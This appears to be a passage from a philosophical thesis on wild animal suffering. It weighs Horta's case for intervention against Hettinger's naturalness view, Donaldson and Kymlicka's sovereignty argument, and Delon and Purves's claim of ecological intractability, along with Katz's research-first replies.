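Some environmentalists believe that things have value at least partly because natural processes, not humans, produced them. Horta calls this view naturocentrism. He replies that something can be valuable because it is natural and also bad because it causes suffering, and that enough suffering could outweigh its value. He adds that naturocentrism gives no reason to oppose helping animals in places that humans have already changed, such as planted forests. He therefore thinks it leaves even more room for intervention than ecocentrism does.

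Ned Hettinger's 2018 defence of respect for an independent nature is a more careful version of the view, and it poses a problem for the second reply. For Hettinger, something is natural to the extent that humans have not influenced it. Naturalness therefore comes in degrees, and a wilderness has more of it than a city park. It can also return, as it has in parts of the Rocky Mountains where old mining roads are now hard to find. Hettinger can object to managing animals in an altered forest because the forest still has some naturalness to lose and could regain more if people left it alone. The objection is weak in a city park. Horta acknowledges that some positions, including an earlier one of Hettinger's, do not fit neatly into his categories.

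Hettinger thinks we already value naturalness in many parts of life. If visitors to Yellowstone learned that park staff controlled the Old Faithful geyser by putting baking soda in it, they would no longer admire it in the same way. We also think less of an athletic performance if it came from steroids. Hettinger thinks a world in which humans decided the weather, chose which species live where, planted every tree and designed every characteristic of their children would be impoverished and lonely, and that only a narcissistic species would want it. In his view, humility and self-control require us to leave room for things that are not our own projects. When humans were few, we lost little by changing nature, but independent nature becomes more valuable as less of it remains. Hettinger's argument therefore treats past intervention as a reason to intervene less, whereas Horta's reply uses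 farming and mining to defend further intervention.

Callicott once objected that humans are part of nature, so Chicago is as natural as the Great Barrier Reef. Hettinger answers that the distinction between the human and the natural is still useful, because without it we could not object that a road through a wilderness makes it less wild.

Hettinger still accepts that wild animals' suffering is bad in itself and gives us a reason to help, sometimes a strong one. He thinks we ought to help when doing so would reduce naturalness only slightly, which is more than Palmer asks of us. For example, it may be right to shoot a dying elk to end its suffering. But he holds that naturalness usually outweighs the reasons for large-scale projects, such as eliminating predators or giving contraceptives to whole populations.

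He also does not oppose every human action in nature. He would have supported wiping out Australia's European rabbits while there were only a few dozen, because their billions of descendants greatly increased human impact on the continent. The same reasoning favours returning wolves to places where humans exterminated them. Someone can therefore consistently accept wolf reintroduction and reject large-scale contraception, since reintroduction may reduce overall human influence while contraception adds to it.

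Hettinger can also explain, without relying on species, why we should rescue human flood victims but not wild ones. Raising houses above the flood line reduces naturalness only a little, while rerouting a migration to avoid spring floods would reduce it a lot. This is the best answer to Horta in the environmental literature discussed here, because it identifies a relevant difference that doesn't depend on who the victims are.

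It doesn't cover every case, though. As Sözmen observes, only an extreme conservationist would regret the extinction of smallpox. Suppose that an equally terrible virus infected only deer, and that eradicating it would reduce nature's independence no more than eradicating smallpox did. Hettinger would have to support eradicating it or explain why the deer's suffering counts for less. His examples also do little to show how much naturalness is worth. Visitors' disappointment at a faked geyser doesn't show that keeping nature independent is worth the agony of a starving herd. Because Hettinger weighs naturalness against suffering, Horta can reply that enough suffering would outweigh naturalness, and Hettinger gives no method for deciding when it would.

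Hettinger's appeal to humility is less vulnerable to that reply. Someone might think that managing the whole biosphere would be arrogant however much suffering it prevented. But the objection is less convincing against limited interventions, since it is hard to see arrogance in a vet who vaccinates a herd and then leaves it alone.

### Wild animals as sovereign communities

Donaldson and Kymlicka base their objection on the animals' interests. In *Zoopolis* they defend the sovereignty of wild animal communities partly by arguing that the animals are competent to deal with the challenges they face. They think any help we give in a disaster should leave the community able to run itself afterwards.

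Horta's main answer is that competence belongs to individuals, and most individual animals lack it. A species may persist for millions of years while nearly all its young die. He compares wild animals' situation to that of people in "irretrievably failed states". Humanitarian intervention usually aims to restore a society to its condition before a disaster. Horta argues that most wild animals never had such a condition, because the food cycles that Donaldson and Kymlicka want to protect are a cause of the disaster. Donaldson and Kymlicka had also suggested that a life without danger would be impoverished, like that of an overprotected child. Horta replies that we would still pull children out of a river full of crocodiles, however much they enjoyed swimming there.

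He also doubts that most animals belong to communities in the relevant sense. Some herds have leaders who decide where to go, but predators and prey do not form a political community any more than two armies at war do. Donaldson and Kymlicka themselves deny that depending on humans is bad for domesticated animals. If a dog can depend on humans and still have a good life, Horta sees no reason to value a wild animal's independence when it leads to an early death. In *Dinamiche della popolazione incontrano l'etica animale*, the Italian translation of a 2017 chapter, he adds that animals free from human control still face other threats to their lives, and that freedom alone does not make a life of suffering good.

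Donaldson and Kymlicka replied to Horta's 2013 paper in the same journal issue. They think he has misunderstood the purpose of sovereignty, which is to protect animals from invasion and displacement. In their view, animals do not have to earn it by forming a cooperative society. Lions prey on gazelles, but both lose if humans plough up the savannah. Even an animal with a bad life can be worse off if a bulldozer kills it. This is a good defence of animals' claim to their territory, but it does not show why sovereignty should also keep out people who come to help.

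Their argument for this relies on a comparison with human states. Murder rates in some countries are almost 100 times those in others, yet nobody would let Japan declare Honduras a failed state and take it over to make its citizens safer. Hondurans have an interest in running their own lives, and powerful countries could use safety as an excuse for conquest. The international community therefore reserves intervention for things like genocide. But the comparison understates Horta's case. Even at its worst, the murder rate in Honduras was about one person in a thousand a year, while a pair of frogs may lose all but two of 10,000 young. If any human society lost its children at that rate, few people would think that respect for its sovereignty ruled out intervention.

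Donaldson and Kymlicka have a stronger argument about what large-scale help would involve. To stop predation on a coral reef, humans would have to keep the animals in separate compartments, and protecting songbirds from falcons would also require confinement. Horta had said that such animals would live as if in sanctuaries, not zoos. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that a sanctuary gives a rescued farm animal more freedom than it had before, whereas confinement would give wild animals less. They accept that we may briefly override an animal's fear, as we do when we vaccinate a frightened child. But many captive wild animals still resist after years of human care, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. They conclude that we should accept predation as a fixed part of wild animals' lives for the foreseeable future, much as we accept that humans are mortal.

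Donaldson and Kymlicka grant Horta in a note that, in species that have huge numbers of young, many animals have little chance of an autonomous or flourishing life. They object that saving these animals would destroy the autonomy of the many others that have such a chance. Horta thinks we should not abandon the majority for the sake of the minority's sovereignty. People who do not add up benefits across individuals may side with Donaldson and Kymlicka, since lifelong confinement is a serious wrong to each animal that would otherwise have lived well.

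But not all changes to food cycles would require cages. Giving a starving herd food and contraceptives, as in Horta's example, would let the animals keep their range and their companions. They would have fewer young, and someone would have to keep feeding them until the shortage ended, so Donaldson and Kymlicka could still object that we had made them dependent on us. That is a much smaller loss of freedom than life in a compartment, and it may well be worth accepting for an animal that would otherwise starve.

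## Ecological uncertainty and the case for research first

Feeding a starving herd helps animals only if it doesn't cause worse suffering later. We can't judge that without some idea of how the herd, its food and the animals around it will respond. In *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, Delon and Purves accept that suffering gives us a reason to prevent it, but they argue that we have no idea how ecosystems would respond to large interventions, and therefore "no reason to predict that interventions would reduce, rather than exacerbate, suffering".

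### Why ecosystems are hard to predict

Katz sets out their reasoning before replying to it. Species in an ecosystem affect one another, so changing one affects others, often in unintended ways. Scientists have no well-tested models of the possible results. Unintended effects are likely to reduce species diversity, which makes an ecosystem less resilient to shocks, so it may shift into an entirely different state. Climate change makes these effects harder to predict.

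Katz adds that even a perfect forecast would not be enough to judge whether an intervention had worked. Suppose a vaccine leaves a forest with 200 more deer and a million fewer beetles. To say whether that is an improvement, we would need to know whether beetles are sentient, how intensely they feel, and whether the average deer or beetle has a life worth living.

Delon and Purves apply their argument to two proposals that rely on gene editing. Sandler and Palmer's *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications* (2025) describes ideas of this kind, such as altering predators so they no longer hunt, or animals with huge broods so they have fewer young.

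A gene drive could spread such a change. It is a piece of DNA that copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so up to 100% of a carrier's offspring inherit it instead of the usual 50%. Suppose each pair leaves two surviving offspring and carriers mate with non-carriers. One carrier of an ordinary gene then leaves one carrier in the next generation on average. With a perfect drive, the number of carriers doubles every generation, so one carrier becomes 1,024 after ten generations. Releasing a few animals could therefore change a whole wild population. A second drive might reverse the genetic change, but Delon and Purves point out that it might not reverse the ecological side effects. For example, it could not bring back a species that had died out in the meantime.

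Small projects avoid most of these risks. But Delon and Purves think that no collection of local projects could make much difference to a global problem, and that scaling a project up brings the uncertainty back.

However, not knowing the side effects of an intervention is no reason to expect them to be bad. If vaccinating 1,000 deer would spare them a painful disease, and the unknown effects on other animals are as likely to be good as bad, those effects cancel out on average and the vaccine is still worth giving. The objection is stronger when we have definite reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and cannot tell which are larger. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* calls this "complex cluelessness". Interventions that change how many animals come to exist are especially likely to produce it.

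Delon and Purves also believe that causing harm is worse than letting it happen. On this view, harming one animal may count for more than sparing another an equal harm, so an intervention has to do clearly more good than harm. Katz replies that most people will still risk causing harm when a problem is bad enough. Many would support military action to stop a genocide, and most accepted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic, though both hurt innocent people. But supporters of these policies thought they had evidence that acting would prevent more harm than it caused. Delon and Purves say we lack such evidence for large interventions in nature.

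### Horta's replies

In the 2017 chapter, Horta argues that uncertainty is only a reason to be careful and to acquire the knowledge we need, not a reason to give up on helping wild animals. Delon and Purves come close to agreeing, since they end by asking for models that predict how interventions would affect biodiversity, ecosystem functioning and animals' wellbeing.

They would disagree more about what we already know. Horta says in the same chapter that, on current knowledge, the best results would come from transforming whole ecosystems that contain a lot of suffering into radically different ones. Their objection applies most strongly to this kind of project, and Horta offers no model that would answer it.

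Horta also argues that doing nothing has victims. In his view, people who fear that intervention would end in disaster overlook that the great majority of sentient animals in the wild already die in agony. He admits that an intervention could make matters worse, but thinks its bad effects would have to be enormous to count against it, given how much animals suffer now.

This reply has some force when an intervention can't make things much worse. A patient who will certainly die within days can reasonably take a risky drug, because the drug can do only limited further harm. But wild populations can grow, so there is no similar limit on the number of victims. Even when a famine is already a disaster, a badly run relief effort can kill thousands more people. To judge an intervention, we have to compare the harm it causes with the harm it prevents, and we can't work that out from the total amount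 of suffering in nature.

Horta is more convincing when he questions what counts as a disaster. Ecologists may use the word when a very different ecosystem replaces an existing one, but this is a disaster for animals only if it leaves them worse off. Animals may fare worse after some conservation successes and better after some ecological upheavals. Delon and Purves therefore cannot assume that a loss of diversity or resilience means more suffering.

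Katz developed the reply to Delon and Purves further in *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026). According to *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, Faunalytics' summary of the article, Katz argues that major disturbances tend to favour animals that breed quickly, mature early and die young. Horta thinks such animals have the worst lives, so he may have a separate reason to avoid disturbing ecosystems.

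### How feeding can multiply the deaths

The following example is not Horta's. Suppose a population of 500 pairs has 1,000 young per pair. If the population is stable, 1,000 of the 500,000 young survive to replace their parents and 499,000 die. Now suppose regular feeding raises the number of adults from 1,000 to 1,100. The 550 pairs have 550,000 young, of which 1,100 survive and 548,900 die. That is 49,900 more early deaths per generation, or 499 for each extra adult.

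If most of these young are sentient and their lives contain more suffering than happiness, as Horta believes, the feeding has probably made things worse. Feeding would be easier to defend if the young died before they could feel anything, or if the adults' lives were good enough to make up for the deaths. If people fed the animals for only one bad season and the population then fell back to 1,000 adults, the extra deaths would occur only once.

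Contraception could prevent the increase. With 1,100 adults, early deaths would stay at 499,000 if each pair produced about 909 young instead of 1,000, a reduction of about 9%. Katz holds that food should always come with fertility control, citing feral cats as an example. If people only feed the cats or treat their illnesses, they multiply until food or care runs short again, whereas neutering reduces the competition between them. Eckerström Liedholm's *Wildlife contraception and welfare* also considers contraception promising, and notes that in many species young animals face especially strong competition for resources. But wild animals currently receive contraceptives by injection, dart or food pellets. This may be practical for a herd of deer, but it is hard to see how anyone would do it for a lake full of fish.

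The number of young also matters a great deal. If each pair of deer has six young in its lifetime and two survive, 100 extra adults mean 200 extra early deaths per generation, not the 49,900 in the example with 1,000 young. Feeding programmes mostly help large animals that breed slowly, so the problem is much smaller for them, but it remains. Horta counts existing feeding programmes as successes in the 2017 chapter without discussing the next generation. The starving herd in his 2013 paper is a better case, because those animals also receive contraceptives.

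Vaccination can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of the deer that run out of winter forage. Katz grants that hunger, predators or another disease may then cause suffering that offsets some of what vaccination prevented, but thinks vaccination is still worthwhile if the original disease is worse than whatever replaces it. Chronic wasting disease, for example, damages a deer's nervous system and wastes its body over 15 to 34 months. Deer that escape it but later starve over a few weeks are probably still better off.

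Interventions also affect other species, and Horta's views on elephants, whales and deserts show that he thinks these effects can matter more than what happens to the animals we set out to help. By his reasoning about elephants, a larger deer herd might reduce suffering by leaving less food for insects and mice. He argues against greening old deserts, even though some of the animals already there would presumably welcome the water. Anyone who accepts that argument should ask whether a permanent waterhole in dry country does more harm than good, though a few weeks of water in a drought would change the landscape much less.

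Horta thinks it is an open question whether global warming will be good or bad for wild animals overall. He expects the answer to depend mainly on whether warming increases or reduces total plant growth on land and in the sea, which is very hard to predict. This caution is reasonable, and he should extend it to feeding and vaccination. The case for helping is strong when the animals breed slowly, the harm is severe and someone controls the population. It is much weaker when people simply keep more animals alive in a species whose parents each have thousands of young.

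### What existing programmes show

People already rescue wild animals from frozen lakes, swamps and floods, return stranded whales to the sea, and run centres for sick, injured and orphaned animals. Sandler and Palmer cite an Australian study in which volunteers who cared for rescued marsupials spent an average of 31.6 hours a week and 5,300 Australian dollars a year on them.

Governments run much larger programmes, mostly for human purposes. Raccoons, coyotes and wolves can pass rabies to dogs and people, and mass vaccination of wildlife has eliminated the disease from large parts of Europe and North America. Scientists have also worked on vaccines against swine fever in wild boar and Ebola in great apes. Parks have fed animals during droughts and hard winters, often because tourists come to see the animals or scientists study them. Horta cites feeding programmes in Zambia in 2002 and in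 Jammu and Kashmir in 2012.

Horta concludes that helping wild animals is a matter of will, not ability. He is right that large programmes are feasible, since the rabies programmes show that people can vaccinate wild animals over a vast area and eliminate a disease. Katz reports that the ecological effects appear to have been mild.

But a programme can achieve its aim without making animals better off overall. Governments that pay for rabies vaccination consider it a success when people and livestock stop catching the disease. A raccoon that escapes rabies goes on to eat eggs and frogs and to have young, and a count of rabies cases does not include the effects on those animals. Sandler and Palmer argue that in an ecosystem a benefit to some animals harms others, so even a modest vaccination programme will not necessarily improve welfare overall. This doesn't show that the rabies programmes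 did more harm than good. Rabies causes severe neurological symptoms for up to two weeks, and sparing animals that is a definite benefit, whereas nobody knows the size or even the direction of the indirect effects.

Katz also objects that a rescued animal returned to the wild competes with others for food, so saving it may leave another hungry. Although rescue is good for the animal concerned, it is therefore a poor way to reduce total suffering. One exception is when the rescued animal competes mainly with organisms that are not sentient.

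### Katz on irreversible change

People who want to wait for better knowledge often point to past mistakes. Settlers introduced rabbits to New Zealand for food and sport. When the rabbits became a pest, people brought in stoats, which turned to eating native birds. Like Sözmen, Katz answers that these were not attempts to help animals, and adds that nobody knows how the changes affected animals' welfare overall. Ecology has also advanced a great deal since the nineteenth century.

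Katz sees a better reason for caution in the fact that some changes are permanent. People who learn how to improve animals' lives in the future may need species, soils and food webs that still exist today, rather as someone building with Lego needs the right pieces. Eckerström Liedholm had discussed similar concerns for the research organisation Wild Animal Initiative in *Persistence and reversibility* (2019), which considers how both knowledge and values may change. Katz proposes counting the possible loss as a cost:

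Expected welfare = W(s) − λ × P

Here W(s) is the expected welfare benefit of an intervention s, λ is the risk that it causes irreversible ecological change, and P is the "irreversibility premium", the future benefit we would expect to lose if that happens. Suppose the expected benefit is 100 units and the premium is 1,000. With a 5% risk of irreversible change, the expected result is 100 − 50 = 50, so the intervention is worth doing. With a 20% risk, the expected result falls to 100 − 200 = −100, and the intervention is not worth doing.

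Katz admits that nobody has the data to calculate the premium, so for now people would have to guess. The premium also assumes that humans will one day use these species and habitats to help animals. If they never gain the knowledge or the will to do so, keeping the options open will not have helped wild animals. The formula does not fully answer Delon and Purves, because it requires an estimate of W(s), which they say we cannot predict for a large intervention. It is most useful for comparing projects whose direct benefits are fairly clear.

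On this basis, Katz rejects eradicating most predators, or using gene drives to alter whole ecosystems, for the foreseeable future. Some more limited projects look better, such as the possible eradication of the warble fly, whose larvae burrow under the skin of deer and cattle and cause great discomfort without killing them. Farmers have largely eliminated the fly from livestock, mainly with insecticides, with no apparent wider effects. Wild deer would graze and breed more without the flies, so Katz would combine eradication with fertility control. The flies' own interests also count if they are sentient.

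Cities are another promising place to begin. They have fewer species, so outcomes should be easier to model, and a species that disappears from a city usually survives elsewhere. Researchers could test riskier methods on islands or in fenced reserves that resemble other ecosystems, though they would learn little about migratory birds or open seas this way. They could adjust their models and methods as results came in, an approach that Delon and Purves also discuss.

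Katz believes that research meant only for the distant future is inadequate because animals are suffering now. But according to the thesis, most of the proposed interventions are not yet feasible, and Faunalytics notes that the 2026 article provides no field protocols or technical data. So in practice, Katz's position still requires a lot of research first. It differs from simply waiting mainly because some of this research would consist of small trials on real populations.

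### Horta's order of work

Horta wants more research too, but he does not think ignorance is the main obstacle. He believes most people would oppose large-scale help even if scientists knew how to provide it, because they think that animals matter little or that nature is already good for them. In the 2017 chapter, he therefore says the most important task is to challenge this idyllic view of nature. He also wants advocates to oppose speciesism, explain how concern for sentient animals differs from environmentalism, and publicise existing aid to show that it is possible. He suggests that the public may find this easier to accept than veganism, since it does not require them to change what they eat.

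Horta calls for research in welfare biology, the science of how well animals' lives go in their environments and what would improve those lives. Ng proposed the field in 1995. Horta wants its researchers to find out which animals suffer most, which ecosystems allow better lives, and how people could help without causing greater harm. He would begin in cities, suburbs, industrial areas and farmland, where environmentalists have less reason to object. Katz favours similar places because the risk of irreversible damage is lower there, so this part of Horta's plan has support from both sides of the argument about uncertainty.

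Horta and Teran (2023), in *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively*, recommend protecting animals from harmful weather, vaccinating them and helping those that live alongside humans. They reject the objection that these measures are impracticable. Animal Ethics' *A new academic paper responds to objections against helping wild animals* (2023) reports that Horta and Teran drew on a survey of several hundred scholars and students in the natural sciences, which indicated that scientists were likely to support work of this kind. Such support is useful for building a new field, but it is not evidence that the work reduces suffering overall. Delon and Purves could also accept all three measures and still deny that anyone knows how to make a large difference.

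By 2025 the field had more funding and more researchers, partly because of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. But Sandler and Palmer report that even supporters of transforming ecosystems accepted that nobody could do so responsibly yet. Some governments had begun to consider wild animals' welfare when deciding whether to move them. *Understanding rewilding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes guidance on this that the Scottish Animal Welfare Commission published in October 2025. It also reports that people in Scotland killed 115 beavers in 2020 and 23 in the year to March 2025, while the number moved elsewhere rose from 32 to 79. This change clearly benefits the beavers, but it protects them from humans and offers little evidence about how to reduce hunger or disease in the wild.

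Changing attitudes faster than knowledge grows is risky. Sandler and Palmer argue that if wild animals' lives are as bad as advocates say, if nobody can improve them, and if welfare matters more than other environmental values, it would seem best to have as few wild animals as possible. The huge decline in wild vertebrates over the past 50 years would then seem good.

Horta can resist this conclusion on his own terms. Fewer elephants may mean more small animals with large broods, so a decline in vertebrates might increase suffering. But someone he had persuaded that nature is mostly suffering might well welcome habitat destruction if they knew nothing about these side effects. Advocates who challenge the idyllic view therefore need to explain at the same time how little anyone knows about the effects of reducing wild populations.
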